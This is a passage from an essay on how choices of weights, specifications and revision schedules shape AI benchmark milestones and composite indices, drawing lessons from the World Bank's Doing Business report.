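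The share of specifications under which a system reaches the milestone depends on how many versions of each rule someone put on the list, just as an average depends on how many similar tests it includes. The share is therefore not the probability that the system has reached the milestone, and a very large number of specifications doesn't solve this. *IPMAN* discusses a political science study that used 3.6 billion. The study appeared to find that research in the field lacks robustness, which led to a dispute about what such an analysis can show. Many scholars think readers should look at which choices change the result instead of at the spread of estimates. The OECD handbook makes a similar distinction between uncertainty analysis, which measures how much a composite varies, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each choice contributes to that variation.

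The last two rows of the table show how someone can choose "reasonable" rules to get a particular answer. An enthusiast can argue that language deserves at least 40 percent of the weight because most office work consists of language, while a skeptic can argue the same for planning because an assistant is useless without it. Both arguments sound fair, but the resulting weightings give 87 percent and 7 percent from the same three scores. Either person could then claim to have tested every reasonable weighting.

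Researchers cannot avoid choosing among specifications by running all of them, because there are too many. *Safety Under Scaffolding* lists 29 choices that could affect its results. With only two options each, they would produce more than 500 million specifications. Its larger, exploratory curve covers nine of the choices in 384 specifications, and the paper states that this leaves some out.

The best protection is to fix the list of rules in advance and let someone with the opposite interest add to it. For weights there is also a way to do without a list, which is to state the condition for a "yes". In the example, the arithmetic mean reaches 100 whenever

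3 × (weight on language) + (weight on reasoning) ≥ 150%

Readers can put in the weights they believe in, and no selection of "reasonable" weights affects the answer.

Anyone can easily recompute a score with different weights once the components are public, but changing the harness or the prompts requires new test runs, as in ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses. METR's sensitivity study limited the work by reusing existing results and mostly changing one choice at a time. AI agents are making larger analyses easier. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reanalyze ten published papers, and the charts mark the three choices that most often overturned each paper's result. But the same agents can just as easily search for a specification that gives the answer somebody wants.

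### When a fixed rule goes out of date

Advances in AI can make a fixed rule outdated within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning prespecified tests in its safety policy.

*Doing Business* shows the drawback of changing the rule whenever there is a good reason. Morck and Shou found a sound economic justification for every major change they examined, but together the changes made the scores much less useful for tracking a country over time.

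A publisher can avoid both problems by committing in advance to a revision procedure instead of a fixed set of tests. For example, it could promise to revise an index on the first day of each quarter, drop any test on which the three best models all score above 90 percent, and take the replacement from a list published six months earlier. If Artificial Analysis had followed such a schedule, critics would have had less reason to suspect that Astra's disappointing score caused the September revision.

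A revision schedule still lets a company release a model just before or after a revision, depending on which version suits it. Some errors also can't wait for the next revision, so the procedure needs an exception for them, with both the original and corrected results published. Morck and Shou would make major changes only to fix problems that an independent review had confirmed, perhaps after a peer-reviewed article had identified them. That is sensible for business regulation, but an AI test may be obsolete before the article appears. They also warned that the World Bank's plan to reset its scales every five years could cause a new controversy each time, and preferred a formula that adjusts the scales continuously. The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar when it recalculates the difficulty of its benchmarks.

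The objection is also weaker for milestones than for rankings. A ranking needs harder tests to separate the leading models, but a model passing a milestone is no reason to change the milestone. If the claim was that AI would match professionals on a certain set of tasks, a harder set defines a new milestone and doesn't change whether AI reached the original one.

Danger thresholds are an exception, because a saturated test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. A laboratory could promise in advance that if a test saturates, it will treat the threshold as crossed until it has better evidence. This would give it a reason to replace its tests before they saturate.

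The most drastic safeguard is to publish no overall verdict. Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the World Bank keep the separate indicators but drop the total score and the ranking, because the weights were arbitrary and the ranking invited political pressure. Two earlier reviews had raised similar objections, but the bank's management rejected them, partly because the ranking attracted attention and partly because others would produce one from the same data. On September 16, 2021, two weeks after the latest review, the World Bank (2021) ended the whole report, citing the reviews and audits that followed the discovery of data irregularities.

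Management's second argument is hard to dismiss for AI. If a laboratory or testing organization published only component scores, companies, investors and journalists would still combine them, using rules they chose after seeing the results.
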